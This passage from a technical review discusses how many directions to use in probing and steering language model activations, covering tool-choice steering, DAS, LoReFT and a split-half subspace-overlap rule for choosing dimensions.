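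Whether extra directions help can also depend on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes with more SAE latents did better on average when the test examples resembled the training data. They then took eight-latent probes that did poorly on altered text, such as sentences in another language, and removed the latents that seemed least relevant. Keeping only one latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but they concluded that a third task needed all eight.

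Luo and colleagues tested whether using labels to compress document embeddings improves prediction. They chose the number of factors by model selection instead of Bai and Ng's criteria. Their autoencoder learns to reconstruct the embedding and predict the label at the same time. They compared it with an autoencoder trained without labels, with principal components and with the uncompressed embeddings. The results below all use LightGBM, a prediction method that combines many decision trees.

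| Task | Measure | Factors learned with labels | Autoencoder without labels | Principal components | Full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in financial news | Accuracy | 0.878 | 0.799 | 0.761 | 0.786 |
| Detecting rare items in AG News | F1 score | 0.659 | 0.480 | 0.170 | 0.571 |
| Prices of kitchen products | Share of variance explained | 0.691 | 0.514 | 0.354 | 0.618 |

Principal components did worst on all three tasks and were especially poor at finding rare items, which made up about 5% of the texts. Luo and colleagues attribute the poor results on rare items to their small share of the data. The comparison with the unsupervised autoencoder is the most informative, since both methods are nonlinear and differ mainly in their use of labels. These are embeddings of whole documents, so the gaps may differ in size in a model's residual stream.

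### What more directions do to steering

In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, the model had a list of 15 tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs of a requested tool and a different target. Adding each pair's steering direction made eight models name the target tool in 56% to 78% of the pairs, while random vectors of the same length did so in at most three of the 210. All 210 directions are differences between the same 15 averages, so they lie in a subspace of at most 14 dimensions.

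Even 14 dimensions can be more than the intervention uses. In a test with 15 real services from five domains, Wu and colleagues replaced each service's average with its domain's average, which leaves at most four dimensions. This didn't change which attempts succeeded or failed in any of the three models tested. Services in the same domain shared the first token of their names, and steering at the last layer could change only that token. Raising the score of the target's first token worked at least as well there. In the middle layers the steering directions had an advantage, which is better evidence that they reflect the choice of tool. A random baseline rules out that any push of that size would work, but it doesn't identify what the direction represents.

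Some properties benefit from a few more directions. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tests whether an edit can make a model answer with a value from a different context, such as the color something has in a painting. Editing along a random direction succeeded 58.3% of the time. Using one direction learned by DAS raised this to 88.3%, two raised it to 96.7%, and four gave full control. In two other models, one learned direction was enough. A direction built from the difference of means did no better than a random one, so a researcher who tried only that method might have concluded that no single direction works.

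Cho and colleagues found with DAS that at most five directions are needed to flip a model's judgment of correctness. Steering along one direction changed Qwen2 7B's rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points.

Adding directions beyond a certain point can make steering worse. *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares subspaces of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 dimensions for steering several attributes at once. Eight dimensions did best on most measures. In larger subspaces, stronger attributes interfered with control of the others.

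Xu and colleagues compared steering with single vectors to LoReFT on TruthfulQA. In Llama 3.1 8B, the leading principal component raised multiple-choice accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7%, while LoReFT raised it to 53.1%. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, LoReFT did best on open-ended questions, raising accuracy from 27.2% to 33.4%, compared with 30.1% for the difference of means. But LoReFT lowered the fluency score from 3.90 to 3.13, while the difference of means raised it slightly. LoReFT differs from the other methods in how it learns as well as in how many directions it uses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of directions.

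### Comparing the subspaces from two halves of the data

If a direction is more than noise, it should appear again in a second set of examples. A researcher can test this by splitting the pairs in half, extracting directions from each half and measuring how much the two subspaces overlap.

Chandak and Yun (2026), in *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection*, turn this check into a rule for choosing the number of directions. The first half supplies a reference subspace of D dimensions, where D is at least as large as the true number. The second half supplies the candidates, its first k directions for each k up to D. For each candidate direction, the researcher computes q, the squared length of its projection onto the reference subspace. A direction inside that subspace has q = 1, and one at right angles to it has q = 0. The squared distance between the two subspaces is then

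D + k − 2(q₁ + … + q_k)

and the rule selects the k with the smallest distance, after an adjustment for the number of directions.

Splitting the data makes weak directions harder to find because each half has fewer examples. For 200 pairs and 4,096 coordinates, the smallest detectable population eigenvalue rises from 5.5σ² to 7.4σ². Chandak and Yun prove that an equal split gives the best agreement between the two estimates.

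Estimates of even a strong direction may differ considerably between the two halves. The two estimates would be about 47 degrees apart for a direction at ICp2's cutoff, and about 70 degrees apart for one at the Gavish–Donoho threshold. Both pairs are still much closer than two random directions. Requiring a cosine of 0.7 (about 46 degrees), as SAE researchers do when they match latents, would therefore reject real directions.

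The adjustment in Chandak and Yun's rule addresses this. Suppose D = 4 and the four candidate directions have q values of 0.47, 0.20, 0.01 and 0. Without the adjustment, each direction adds 1 − 2q to the squared distance. This amount is positive for all four, so the rule would select none. One of their adjustments subtracts 0.79 per direction for a table of this shape.

| Directions kept | Squared distance | After adjustment |
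|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 4.06 | 3.27 |
| 2 | 4.66 | **3.08** |
| 3 | 5.64 | 3.27 |
| 4 | 6.64 | 3.48 |

The adjusted rule selects two. It keeps directions with a signal-to-noise ratio above about 22, close to the Gavish–Donoho threshold, and doesn't require an estimate of the noise variance. Chandak and Yun also show how to set the adjustment to limit false positives when the data contain only Gaussian noise. Their proofs assume the noise is independent and equally large in every coordinate, but the overlap is easy to compute and interpret without that assumption.

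Instead of splitting the data, *Neural FOXP2* measures stability by drawing many random samples with replacement. It computes the subspace from each sample and takes the median overlap between them, scaled so that identical subspaces score 1. Any two samples share about 40% of the original examples, so their subspaces can agree partly because of noise in the shared examples, a problem that separate halves avoid.

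How the researcher splits the data also matters. If pairs from one template fall in both halves, the template's own direction will reappear and look like a property of the model. Keeping each template entirely in one half, and keeping copies and paraphrases together, prevents this. A difference that runs through all the templates, such as longer correct answers, will still appear in both halves. Detecting it takes new pairs whose correct answers are not longer than the incorrect ones.
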